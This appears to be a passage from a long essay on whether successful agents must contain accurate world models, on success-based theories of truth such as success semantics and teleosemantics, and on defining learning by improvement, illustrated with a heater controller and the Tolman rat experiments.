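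The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents learned from each amount of training data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

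Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, yet the method still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained ones. Longer goals stopped improving the recovered models after a point. For agents with 500 steps of training, the error stayed near 0.155 however long the goals were, probably because long goals reveal the agent's own model, which was still inaccurate. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

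The agents in this experiment all planned with an explicit model, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim that agents with other designs must also contain a model depends on the proof.

### Average performance and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Agents that choose at random still reveal a model if δ is below 0.5, but a less precise one. For 50 pushes, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

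The assumption that the agent does well on every goal is harder to meet. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's regret is low on average. Regret here is the fraction of the best possible chance of success that the agent loses.

Nayebi treats each choice between "at most k" and "more than k" as a bet. Let m, the margin, be the amount by which the better side's chance exceeds one half, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Then

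regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

If the better side has a 75% chance, m is 0.25 and the regret is two-thirds of w. An average regret of 0.02 on such bets means the agent picks the worse side 3% of the time. When the two sides are almost equally likely, a wrong choice adds almost no regret, so an agent with low regret could pick either side. But these close bets become a smaller share of all bets as the number of attempts grows.

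For n attempts and an average regret of δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

t/√n + δ̄/c

plus a term of order 1/n. The constants t and c depend on where the analyst draws the line between close bets and clear ones. If a clear bet is one with a margin of at least 0.25, t is √3 and c is 2/3. With δ̄ = 0.02 and the last term left out, the bound is

- for 100 attempts: 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20
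- for 10,000 attempts: 0.017 + 0.03, or about 0.05

This bound does not shrink to zero as the goals get longer, unlike Richens and colleagues' bound. An average regret of 0.02 allows the agent to fail completely on 2% of the bets, however many attempts each involves. The bound also limits only the average error, so the agent could be badly wrong about a few actions.

Nayebi also shows that agents that can't see the whole state need a suitable memory. Suppose two corridors end at identical blank walls. Turning left leads to the robot's charger 75% of the time from one corridor and 25% of the time from the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the corridors, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two is at least 1/3. If a tenth of its bets are like this, its average regret over all its bets is at least 0.033. A robot that averages 0.02 over the same full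 set of bets must therefore remember something about which corridor it came along.

This result depends on Nayebi's assumption that each side is clearly better in some share of the bets. If turning left were nearly always right, a robot that always bet on the left would have low regret without needing a memory, just as the heater stuck on one setting didn't need a model.

### Errors that cost nothing

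An agent can bet perfectly without having perfect probabilities. If an event has a 60% chance and the agent thinks the chance is 90%, the agent still bets on the right side. Nayebi proves that two partly hidden environments can differ in their probabilities while the best bet is the same in every test, so an agent with a model of the wrong environment could still make the best bet every time.

More varied bets expose the error. Suppose the agent can bet on the event or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and that this chance varies from one bet to the next. An agent that thinks the event has a 90% chance will wrongly turn down a ticket with a 75% chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error in the probabilities recovered from the agent's choices is at most

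2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. With one lottery, it corresponds to an error of 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half every time. The more ticket prices the misspecified bettor faces, the more likely its false belief is to cost it money.

In 2020 Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver introduced a general way to describe errors that don't affect planning, which they called value equivalence. Many planners judge an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, where the value v(s′) is the total reward the agent expects from that state onwards. Such a planner uses its model only to calculate the average of

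r + βv(s′)

where β is a factor, at most 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they always give the same answer to this calculation.

For example, suppose a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the robot can expect to earn 10 points after entering room A and 20 after entering room B. Its model predicts that the door always leads to room C, which is worth 15. The prediction is wrong every time, but the average value is 15 both in the model and in reality, so the robot makes the same plan as it would with a correct model. If a new task makes room A worthless and leaves the other two unchanged, the true average falls to 10 while the model still predicts 15. The robot may then choose the door when another option is better.

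A model can contain many errors that don't affect a narrow set of tasks. In an environment with 100 states, a model needs 99 independent numbers to give the probabilities of the next state after one action, since the probabilities must sum to 1. If the model has the rewards right, each value function imposes at most one equation on those numbers. Three value functions therefore leave at least 96 of them undetermined, while 99 suitably different ones determine them all. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true model is left.

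An agent can succeed without value equivalence, because it can misjudge every value and still choose well. If its model overestimates the value of every action in a state by 5 points, the agent will rank the actions correctly and choose the best one. However, a designer who tests an agent on only a few tasks learns little about how it will perform on others, even if it made no mistakes on those tested.

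### What the theorems leave open

The goals that Richens and colleagues use require the robot to choose a side before it first pushes the door. If it could push the door 100 times before choosing, it could start with a completely false value of p and still do well. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the heater's success, because the heater can correct itself after each reading.

The theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The method depends on this assumption because a robot can't press a button 50 times if the first press destroys it.

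The theorems also assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same, so they do not cover drift. Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose a heater's indicator light and its heating element always come on together. A controller can plan for any room temperature without having learned whether the light's circuit powers the element or the element's circuit powers the light. If someone removes the bulb, the controller needs that information to predict whether the element will still come on.

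Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a model of the world from an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. A table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though none of its entries would be probabilities.

Finally, all these results assume an agent that already performs well. They imply that an agent with a badly wrong model will perform badly on some goals, but not that it will ever notice or improve. They don't rule out a robot that never stops making the same wrong choice at the sticky door.

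## Whether truth can be defined by success

The heater's model counts as false because its controller stores ĝ = 4 when each unit of power adds g = 2 degrees. But the stored 4 is only a pattern of electric charge, which can be false only if it has content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way. An engineer would probably call the 4 a wrong estimate of the room's response, while an observer of the kind described in the previous section could attribute a true belief to the same heater.

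Some philosophers hold that the content of a belief is whatever must be true for actions based on it to succeed. If they are right, a successful agent's beliefs may be true even when they seem false, so some apparent successes of false models would need no explanation.

### Ramsey and Whyte

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in his 1927 paper "Facts and Propositions", using the example of a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. This behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey proposed calling it a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey applied this only to simple beliefs and excluded those that people express in words.

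J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, in a theory known as success semantics. He proposed, roughly, that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

Suppose we want to know what a hiker's mental state represents. When she is thirsty, the state makes her drink from her flask. When she wants a lighter pack, it makes her empty the flask, and when she wants to put out a campfire, it makes her pour the flask over the flames. Whisky in the flask would be enough for a lighter pack, but it would make the fire worse. The more desires the state can help satisfy, the closer its truth condition comes to "there is water in the flask".

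A single lucky success doesn't make a belief true. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) gives the example of someone who thinks that the 4 o'clock train leaves at 5, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (Papineau 1993) deals with such cases by requiring a belief's truth condition to guarantee success for every action based on that kind of belief. The belief about the train fails this test, because it would make the traveller late whenever his watch was right. For beliefs that nobody acts on, such as beliefs about the distant past, Papineau says the truth condition is what would guarantee success if someone did act on them.

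### A true belief in the heater

Whyte's formula can be applied to the heater by treating the stored 4 as its belief and the target temperature as its desire. The result depends on how soon the room has to be warm. After k attempts, the room misses its target of 20 degrees above the outside temperature by 20(1 − g/4)^k degrees. The table shows which values of g bring the room within 2 degrees of the target by the last attempt allowed.

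| Attempts allowed | Values of g that guarantee success | Is the belief true when g = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 to 4.4 | No |
| 3 | 2.14 to 5.86 | No |
| 4 | 1.75 to 6.25 | Yes |
| No limit | Above 0 and below 8 | Yes |

Truth and success coincide in the heater example if the heater only has to reach its target eventually. The stored 4 then means that each unit of power adds more than 0 and less than 8 degrees, which is true. By the same reasoning, a stored 0.8 means that each unit adds less than 1.6 degrees, which is false, and the controller that stores it fails.

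If the heater must sometimes get the temperature exactly right on the first attempt, only g = 4 guarantees success, and the belief is false. So the content of the number depends on the range of goals it is used for. Similarly, in the theorems in the previous section, more varied goals require a more accurate model.

### Several beliefs behind one action

Most actions depend on more than one belief. The hiker may believe that there is water in her flask and that the flask is in the car. If she left the flask at home, she will go thirsty even though her belief about the water is true. Papineau points out that a definition of truth by success can't solve this problem by requiring her other beliefs to be true, because it would then use truth to define truth.

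The usual answer is to compare actions that share a belief. Suppose states A and B make the hiker go to the car for a drink. This works if there is water in the flask and the flask is in the car. States B and C make her go to the car to fetch the flask for washing, which works if the flask is dirty and in the car. Both actions require the flask to be in the car, so that is the content of B. The content of A is then the rest of the first condition, that there is water in the flask. Papineau compares this to solving simultaneous equations for all of an agent's beliefs at once.

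### Obstacles that nobody thought of

Robert Brandom raised a harder problem in a 1994 paper, "Unsuccessful Semantics". Someone may act only on true beliefs and still fail because of something they have no belief about. For example, a person may correctly believe that they poured water into a flask but not know that the flask has a hole.

Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. The hole makes this extra belief false, so the failure does come from a false belief. Nanay argues that the reply fails however one defines the extra belief. If it is the belief people need before they will act, it is too weak, because people often try things believing only that they have a chance, and having a chance doesn't guarantee success. If it is whatever further belief would guarantee success if all the agent's beliefs were true, then true beliefs lead to success by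 definition, and the formula is empty.

González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is premature, because comparing actions can still show what a particular belief contributes. His own objection is that these comparisons may never remove every unwanted condition from the belief's content. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling, and can act on this by cooking pasta or by using the water to mark 100 °C on a thermometer. Rotten pasta would spoil only the first action and salty water only the second, so comparing them removes both conditions from the content of the belief. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, because it makes water boil at a lower temperature, and so would someone knocking over the pot. Further comparisons might remove these conditions too, but a real agent is disposed to act on a belief in a limited number of ways, and one obstacle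 may spoil them all. The belief that the water is boiling would then also be a belief that this obstacle is absent.

The heater example has the same difficulty. The heater's first attempt succeeds if each unit adds 4 degrees and nobody has left a window open, so the stored 4 seems to be partly about the window. If the heater can keep correcting, an open window that takes away a constant 10 degrees doesn't affect whether it succeeds. But the mains supply has to work in either case, and no one would say that the number 4 represents the mains supply.

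Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, defend the guarantee by arguing that nobody has to think of every obstacle in advance. On their view, someone who raises a glass knows implicitly that it wasn't glued to the table, in the sense that they would be justified in believing this if they considered the matter. González de Prado Salas replies that this covers only actions that succeed. If the glass is glued down, success semantics has to explain the failure by a false belief, but failing to raise a glass doesn't justify anyone in believing that it was free.

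### Weaker links between truth and success

Nanay gives up the guarantee of success and limits the theory to the mental states that directly guide movement. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. If they represent these correctly, they are more likely to succeed, whatever else they believe, but they could still fail, for example if the apple exploded. For Nanay, the content of such a state is the condition that, when it holds, makes the action more likely to succeed.

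These states are not ordinary beliefs. Nanay describes people who learn to throw a basketball accurately while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. When they take the goggles off, they miss at first and have to learn again, although their beliefs about where the basket is have not changed. Similarly, the people who reached under a mirror reversal knew about the mirror, but this did not correct their fastest movements.

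This version faces a difficulty because too many conditions raise the probability of success. Suppose a frog's tongue lands where the frog aims 80% of the time and a centimetre to the right 10% of the time. If the fly is at the point of aim, the frog has an 80% chance of catching it, but if the fly is a centimetre to the right, the chance also rises, from almost nothing to 10%. The chance rises too if the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere and the frog is there as well. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because the frog does even better if the fly is at the point of aim and there is no wind. González de Prado Salas uses a similar example to argue that Nanay cannot pick out the right content.

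Simon Blackburn's version avoids the guarantee in a different way, by explaining only the actions that succeed. For him, part of a representation refers to a thing if actions based on that part typically succeed, when they do, partly because of something about the thing. An action that fails because of an unexpected obstacle is therefore not a counterexample. However, a bird that catches an insect succeeds partly because of the state of the air. Someone studying flight would explain the catch partly by the air, while most people would mention only the insect. González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to decide which of these explanations determines the content.

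### What counts as getting what one wants

Whyte's formula also relies on the fulfilment of desires. Desires are about something, so they have content too, and Papineau objects that the formula explains one kind of content by assuming another. Defining a desire's object as whatever people get when they act on the desire with true beliefs doesn't help, because this only links the content of beliefs to the content of desires, without settling either. If someone reinterpreted all of the hiker's beliefs about water as beliefs about gin, and all her desires for water as desires for gin, it would still hold that she gets what she wants when her beliefs are true.

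Whyte answered by starting with some basic desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives the example of chocolate. A desire is for chocolate if getting chocolate makes the desire go away and makes the person more likely to repeat whatever they did to get it. Whyte needs both conditions because a glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

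Even so, a good imitation could meet both conditions for someone who wanted only real chocolate. The account works better for urges such as an itch. A sensation relieves an itch, so an imitation cannot have fooled the person.

Other desires, such as the desire to be cremated, can't reinforce anything when they are fulfilled. Whyte therefore proposed using the basic desires to find the content of some beliefs, and then using those beliefs to find the content of the remaining desires. Chandler argues that this cannot work, because the formula covers every desire a belief can combine with. If a belief combines only with basic desires, it can't be used to find the content of the others. If it also combines with other desires, one needs to know their content before finding the belief's. The objection is weaker if one solves for all the beliefs and desires together, treating the basic desires as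 known, but Whyte described the procedure as a series of steps.

Blackburn's definition also takes success for granted, so it does not answer Papineau by itself. An engineer can state a machine's goal, such as the heater's target of 20 degrees. But the target then gets its content from what the engineer wants, and the same question arises about the engineer's wants.

### Content from selection

Papineau's own answer is that a desire is for the result it has the biological purpose of producing. This is a form of teleosemantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes as deriving a representation's content from the function of whatever makes it or responds to it. A thing's function is usually the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it. Learning can count as such a process. If a pigeon learns to press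 a bar because doing so brings food, the purpose of the pressing is to get food, even though the habit is not innate.

Papineau illustrates the theory with vervet monkeys in a later chapter, *Teleosemantics*. These monkeys respond to the leopard alarm call by running into the trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first versions of the theory, distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, which here is the monkey that hears the call. The consumer's response determines what the call means. The leopard call means that there is a leopard because running into the trees has helped monkeys survive when there was one.

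This allows for error. If a monkey gives the leopard call because of a shadow, the call is false, since leopards, not shadows, explain why monkeys respond to it as they do. A theory on which a belief represents whatever causes it has trouble explaining error. A plastic ice cream can make someone believe there is an ice cream in front of them, so on that theory the belief would represent "real or plastic ice cream" and be true even when the ice cream is plastic.

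Teleosemantics can also describe a belief that is useful because it is false. Natural selection may have given people a tendency to believe that they won't be hurt in battle, so that they do not flinch. If a belief were true whenever it served any biological purpose, this one would be true even when held by soldiers about to be wounded. Papineau replies that the normal purpose of a belief is to help satisfy desires. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt, and fights because he believes he will, doesn't get what he wants if he is wounded. His belief is then false, even if it helps his side win and so helps him leave descendants.

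A representation can have a meaning even if it has never been used before. Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* illustrates this with the dances honeybees use to direct one another to food. The angle of the dance shows the direction relative to the sun, and the number of waggles shows the distance. A bee may perform a combination that no bee has performed before. The dance still has a meaning, and can be false, because natural selection favoured the general rule that matches dances to places.

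More broadly, a representation can be said to mean whatever some process, such as evolution, learning or engineering, has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a landscape and not the other way round, since the mapmaker changed the map to fit the landscape.

### Where the heater's number came from

On this view, the heater's success does not determine what its stored 4 means. Suppose an installer measured the response in another house, found that each unit of power added 4 degrees, and stored that number so that the heater would choose the right power at the first attempt. Because the number was stored to match the response, it means that each unit adds 4 degrees. It is therefore false in a house where each unit adds 2, even if the heater eventually succeeds.

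Now suppose the manufacturer tried many numbers and kept 4 because it made the temperature settle smoothly in most houses. It worked in those houses because each unit of power added more than 0 and less than 8 degrees. If that is what the 4 means, it is true. But the controller could equally well store 1/4, the number of units by which it should change the power for each degree of error. That number may be an instruction rather than a description of the house, in which case it could be good or bad but not false.

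If a fault wrote the 4 into the controller's memory, the number is like the new bee dance. The 4 means that each unit adds 4 degrees if the engineers designed that part of the memory to hold a measured response. So it is correct to call ĝ = 4 a false belief about the room if some process gave the number the function of matching the room, but the heater's behaviour alone doesn't show that any process did.

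A representation's history can also leave its content unclear. When a window is open, the heater that resets ĝ each evening settles at 4/3, which is correct as the ratio of warming to power but wrong as the effect of one more unit of power. As long as the target stays the same, the process that selected the number fits both interpretations equally well, so it doesn't settle whether the number is true. González de Prado Salas suggests that teleosemantics in general has trouble separating what a representation means from the other conditions that past successes had in common.

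### Old meanings in a changed environment

In teleosemantics, a representation's meaning depends on its past, so drift can make it false without changing what it means. If the heater's 4 means that each unit adds 4 degrees, it is true only briefly in the house whose insulation improves every year, although the heater keeps reaching its target for nearly six years. On Whyte's formula, with no limit on the number of attempts, the 4 would be true for all of that time and become false only when the heater began to fail.

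Artiga makes a similar distinction between an adaptation, which past selection produced, and an adaptive trait, which is useful now. Elephants' tusks are probably an adaptation, but they are no longer adaptive where people hunt elephants for ivory. In the same way, a representation can keep a meaning it acquired in an environment that has since disappeared.

It is harder to say how long the old meaning lasts, because teleosemantics doesn't specify when a meaning changes. Suppose leopards die out where the vervet monkeys live, and a different predator, one that can't climb trees, replaces them. The leopard call works as well as before, but it is now always false if it means "leopard" and still true if it means "a danger that you can escape by climbing". Once the new predator has been the reason for the call's survival for many generations, even someone who preferred the first interpretation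 would have to accept that the meaning had changed.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) lists the explanation of error as one advantage of such theories, but notes that they are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on history. An exact copy of the heater's controller that formed by chance would warm the room just as well, but on these theories nothing in it would have content.

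### Whether such a truth can explain success

People often explain a person's success by the truth of their beliefs. In Artiga's example, John gets a beer because he believes that there is one in the fridge and he is right. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that this kind of explanation is threatened if content is defined partly by success, and Nicholas Shea developed the argument in 2007. If a true belief is defined as one that leads to success, then saying that John succeeded because his belief was true is like Molière's character saying that a drug makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea accepts that the explanation has some value, because it rules out luck, but considers it thin.

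On Whyte's formula, a heater that can keep correcting succeeds because its belief is true, and its belief is true because g lies in the range where the heater succeeds. But the heater's success has a good explanation that doesn't mention truth, which is that g is 2 and any value between 0 and 8 makes the errors shrink. Deflationists, who think that calling a belief true adds little to stating it, explain all such successes this way. They would say, for example, that John succeeded because he believed there was beer in the fridge and there was. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, reports the objection that these explanations lose the generality of the explanation by truth, which applied to any true belief.

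Artiga defends teleosemantics by separating past from present success. Past successes determine what a representation means, and its truth can then explain a new success that played no part in fixing that meaning. Shea had already rejected this defence because it only places the new case in the same pattern as the old ones. But the vervet monkeys' leopard alarm call supports Artiga. Climbing a tree in response to the call saves the monkeys today because a leopard is there today and would have caught them on the ground. Past successes determine only that the call is true when a leopard is there. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* also argues, against Godfrey-Smith, that theories of this kind can explain successful behaviour.

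Shea's own solution was to add a condition that does not mention success. A representation R must carry information about the condition C that it represents, which means that

chance(C given R) > chance(C without R)

The difference must hold within some region and have a natural cause. Carrying this information must also be part of why the system evolved. When a representation meets these requirements, calling it true means more than saying that it leads to success.

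Artiga doubts that this is enough. Male fireflies of one species approach the flashes that females use to attract them, but females of another species imitate the flashes and eat the males that come. The signal makes both a mate and a predator more likely to be nearby, so the information it carries doesn't explain why one male succeeds. A new bee dance raises another problem. If a bee performs it only once, and wrongly, the dance has never occurred together with food at the place it indicates. It then carries no information about food there, so Shea's conditions give it no content.

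For the heater, Shea's condition depends on how the stored number varies between houses. If the factory stores 4 in every heater, the number carries no information about any particular house, and the condition gives no reason to treat it as being about the response. Suppose installers measure the response in each house and store the result. One house in ten has a response close to 4, but nine in ten of the heaters that store 4 are in such houses. A stored 4 then carries information about the response, and the heater in the house where g = 2 has a false belief because its installer made a mistake. Its 4 still carries the same information as the 4 in a house where the measurement was right, so the information can't explain why one heater reaches its target at the first attempt and the other falls 10 degrees short. The results differ because each unit of power adds 4 degrees in one house and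 2 in the other.

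## Whether learning can be defined by success

Explaining success by learning is open to the same charge of circularity as explaining it by truth. Suppose a heater misses its target temperature by 10 degrees one week and reaches it exactly the next, and its owner says it improved because it learned. If "learned" means only "came to succeed", the owner's explanation just repeats that the heater came to succeed.

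A definition is circular, in one sense of the word, if it uses the term it defines, either directly or through other terms, as in "To learn is to improve by learning." "To learn is to come to succeed" is not circular in this sense, because people can recognize success without knowing what learning is. For example, anyone with a thermometer can tell whether a room has reached its target temperature.

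An explanation is empty if the cause it gives is just another name for what it is meant to explain. The owner's explanation has this fault, even though the definition behind it isn't circular.

A proof is circular if it assumes its own conclusion. Theorems about learning rarely do this openly, but some have assumptions so close to their conclusions that the proof adds little. Lewandowski and colleagues' proof that an agent does worse when it stops learning is an example, because they chose an objective on which such an agent scores zero. An assumption is more useful if someone can check it without already knowing whether the conclusion is true. For example, an engineer can measure a few houses, find that each unit of power adds between 1 and 4 degrees, and deduce that a controller storing ĝ = 4 will eventually reach its target in all of them.

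### Improving with experience

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gives a widely used definition of learning in terms of success. A program learns from experience, with respect to a set of tasks and a performance measure, if its measured performance on those tasks improves with the experience.

Whether the heater learns by this definition depends on the set of tasks. When it corrects its power and leaves ĝ at 4, its errors shrink, so it learns to warm the room by 20 degrees. But if someone asks for 30 degrees and the controller plans afresh, it does no better than it would with no experience.

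The words "with experience" are also a problem, because they cover improvement that experience didn't cause. In the house whose insulation improves every year, the heater's first attempt falls 10 degrees short at the start and is exactly right two years later, but only because the task has become easier. Someone who guesses coin tosses may, by luck, get four of the first ten right and seven of the next ten. To exclude such cases, "with experience" has to mean "because of experience", and testing that requires comparing the agent with a similar one that lacks the experience.

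*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes such a test, which compared 13 AI agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island with 13 otherwise identical newcomers. When asked to put as many objects as possible onto a landmark called the Spire, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. When asked to throw a block onto the Spire, three of the experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the newcomers. Both groups faced the same tasks, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. The experienced agents could have carried over what they learned only through their memory files.

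A learner can also succeed because someone or something else did the work. *Agentivism* (2026) argues that a person's performance is no longer enough to show learning when an AI system can do part of the task. It counts only lasting growth in what the person can do as learning, which a teacher could test by taking the AI system away. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI agents that provide services, similarly holds that an agent that has saved more records has learned only if its experience later improves its performance on new tasks.

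These refinements make improvement better evidence of learning, but they don't answer the complaint about empty explanations. If an agent's learning consists in doing better on later tasks, it can't explain why the agent does better on them.

### Learnable environments

Theorists often call a set of environments learnable if there is a single agent whose average regret shrinks to zero in every one of them. Traps can make a set unlearnable, because an agent may be unable to find out which environment it is in without risking a permanent loss.

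The requirement that one agent do well in all the environments is important. If the set contains only a house with g = 2, a heater that the factory has fixed at 10 units will have no regret there, even though it has learned nothing. If the set also contains a house with g = 4, where the right setting is 5 units, a heater that applies the same power u in both houses misses its target by |20 − 2u| degrees in the first and |20 − 4u| in the second. The two misses add up to at least 10 degrees for any u, so at least one is 5 degrees or more.

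A heater whose average miss shrinks to zero in both houses must therefore come to behave differently in them. Since it starts out the same in both, only its observations can have caused the difference. Success in only one house wouldn't show that its observations affect its actions. The argument isn't circular, because it infers what causes the heater's actions from the heater's results.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can keep learning without its average regret ever vanishing. For example, the controller described earlier, which is always a day behind a slowly changing g, would do much worse if it stopped updating, yet a set of environments that change like this is not learnable. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual focus on optimal policies and total expected reward conflicts with the aims of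 research on agents that never stop learning. If they are right, vanishing regret is a poor definition of learning for such agents.

### Rats that learned without food

An animal may also learn something and have no reason to use it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze, once a day for 17 days, and counted each rat's wrong turns. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third found it only on the last seven days.

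The third group's errors fell sharply on day 12. If rats learned only from reward, Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, the group should have shown no improvement until after day 11, and then improved only as fast as the first group had in its early days. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group then did as well as the rats that had found food every day, while Ormrod reports that it did even better. These rats had found food only once before day 12, and one meal can't have taught them the whole route, so they must have learned much of it during the ten days without food, when their wrong turns gave little sign of it.

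Tolman concluded that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned. Ormrod describes another experiment in which performance fell without any sign of forgetting. Rats that had been running a maze for bran mash, a favourite food, slowed down when the experimenter replaced it with sunflower seeds. They became slower than rats that had received sunflower seeds all along.

These experiments don't settle whether learning needs a reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory textbooks and criticises the persistent claim that the maze results prove that learning needs no reward. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* notes that even the rats that never found food improved a little. Perhaps getting out of the maze was itself a reward. But whatever caused the learning, the number of wrong turns before day 11 was a poor measure of it.

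A defender of definitions by success could point out that finding the end of the maze quickly was not yet a goal for the unfed rats, so their wrong turns were not failures. The defender could then define learning as gaining, through experience, the ability to do better given a reason to try, even if the agent never uses that ability. The second group had the same treatment as the third for ten days, so it had presumably learned as much by then, although it never got the chance to show it.

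*Latent learning* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning. It suggests that what an AI system learns in its weights may be tied to the form of its original task, and that keeping a memory of particular experiences could help it make more flexible use of information that didn't matter for that task.

### The law of effect

Psychologists had a similar argument about the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike proposed in 1898. According to this law, animals become more likely to repeat actions that have satisfying results. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Later psychologists spoke of reinforcers, and some defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthens the response before it, which seems to make the law true by definition.

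Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answers the charge of circularity, which the psychologist Leo Postman had made in a review. He points out that the definition of a reinforcer isn't circular, because an experimenter can tell that a response has become stronger without knowing anything about reinforcers. He adds that no serious theorist has tried to prove the law by assuming it. Yet he admits that something still seems wrong, and he calls this problem "pseudo-circularity". Some change always follows an action, even if it is only the feeling of having moved. So whenever an action becomes stronger, it seems that one can call whatever followed it a reinforcer.

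Meehl considered other ways to define reinforcers and rejected them. Defining them by pleasure doesn't work for motives that people aren't aware of, or for simple animals. Defining them by a shared physical property doesn't work either, because food, water and the switching off of a light have no obvious one in common. And psychologists didn't know enough about the nervous system to define reinforcement by what happens inside it.

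He therefore imagines a Martian scientist who knows nothing of rewards and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. Each right turn twists its body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also brings the rat to a knotty wooden box and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. Rats go wherever the seeds are, and without the seeds they develop no preference. The Martian also finds that the seeds have less effect on rats that have just eaten, and none of these findings follows from the definition of a reinforcer.

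The next step is to predict that if seeds strengthen right turns in this maze, they will also strengthen other actions in other places, such as pressing a lever in a box. Meehl proposes a weak form of the law, that anything that reinforces one response will also reinforce others in other situations. A strong form adds that all learning involves such a reinforcer. Both could be false, so neither is true by definition. Even the claim that the seeds will have the same effect on the next rat in the original maze is a real prediction.

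There is evidence that the predictions sometimes fail. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment in which pigeons that had just been rewarded in one place had to move to another to get the next reward. The pigeons changed places more often, and the response that had earned the first reward did not increase there. One interpretation is that the reward signaled where to find the next one. A defender of the law could answer that it strengthened the habit of changing places. Meehl thought such defenses do no harm if some other experiment could confirm or refute them. The rats used to bran mash slowed down when they were given sunflower seeds, which also suggests that what works as a reward depends on the animal's history.

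Meehl's reply partly carries over to learning. Suppose two heaters have each found the 10 units that warm a room by 20 degrees. The first did so by correction and still stores ĝ = 4, while the second has re-estimated ĝ as 2. If both must now plan afresh for 30 degrees, the first applies 7.5 units and warms the room by only 15 degrees, while the second applies 15 units and warms it by 30. An engineer who says that only the second has learned how the room responds is predicting results nobody has yet observed. Rats passed a comparable test in an experiment by Tolman and two colleagues, which Ormrod describes. The rats found their usual path to food blocked and had 18 others to choose from. Few took the paths next to the blocked one, and the most common choice was a path that would have been a short cut to the food.

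But there is no general law that whatever an agent learns in one situation helps it in others. An experimenter can put the same seeds into every maze, but what the second heater learned applies to only one room. If someone moves it to a house where each unit adds 4 degrees, its first attempt will overheat the room by 20 degrees, and this won't show that it had learned nothing before. So we can predict something from the claim that an agent has learned only if we know what it learned and where that should help. Once we know that, we can usually give a better explanation, just as "the rat turned right to get seeds" is better than "a reinforcer followed its right turns". For example, the second heater succeeds at 30 degrees because it stores 2 and each unit really adds 2 degrees.

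### Knowledge that nobody uses

If learning means gaining knowledge, we can define learning without mentioning success only if we can define knowledge that way too. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looks for such a definition that would apply to any physical system. He asks how anyone could tell whether knowledge was accumulating in a given region of space, such as a notebook or a computer's memory.

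Learning could be defined as the region coming to look more like the thing it represents. This definition would work for a paper map but exclude the same map stored as zeros and ones.

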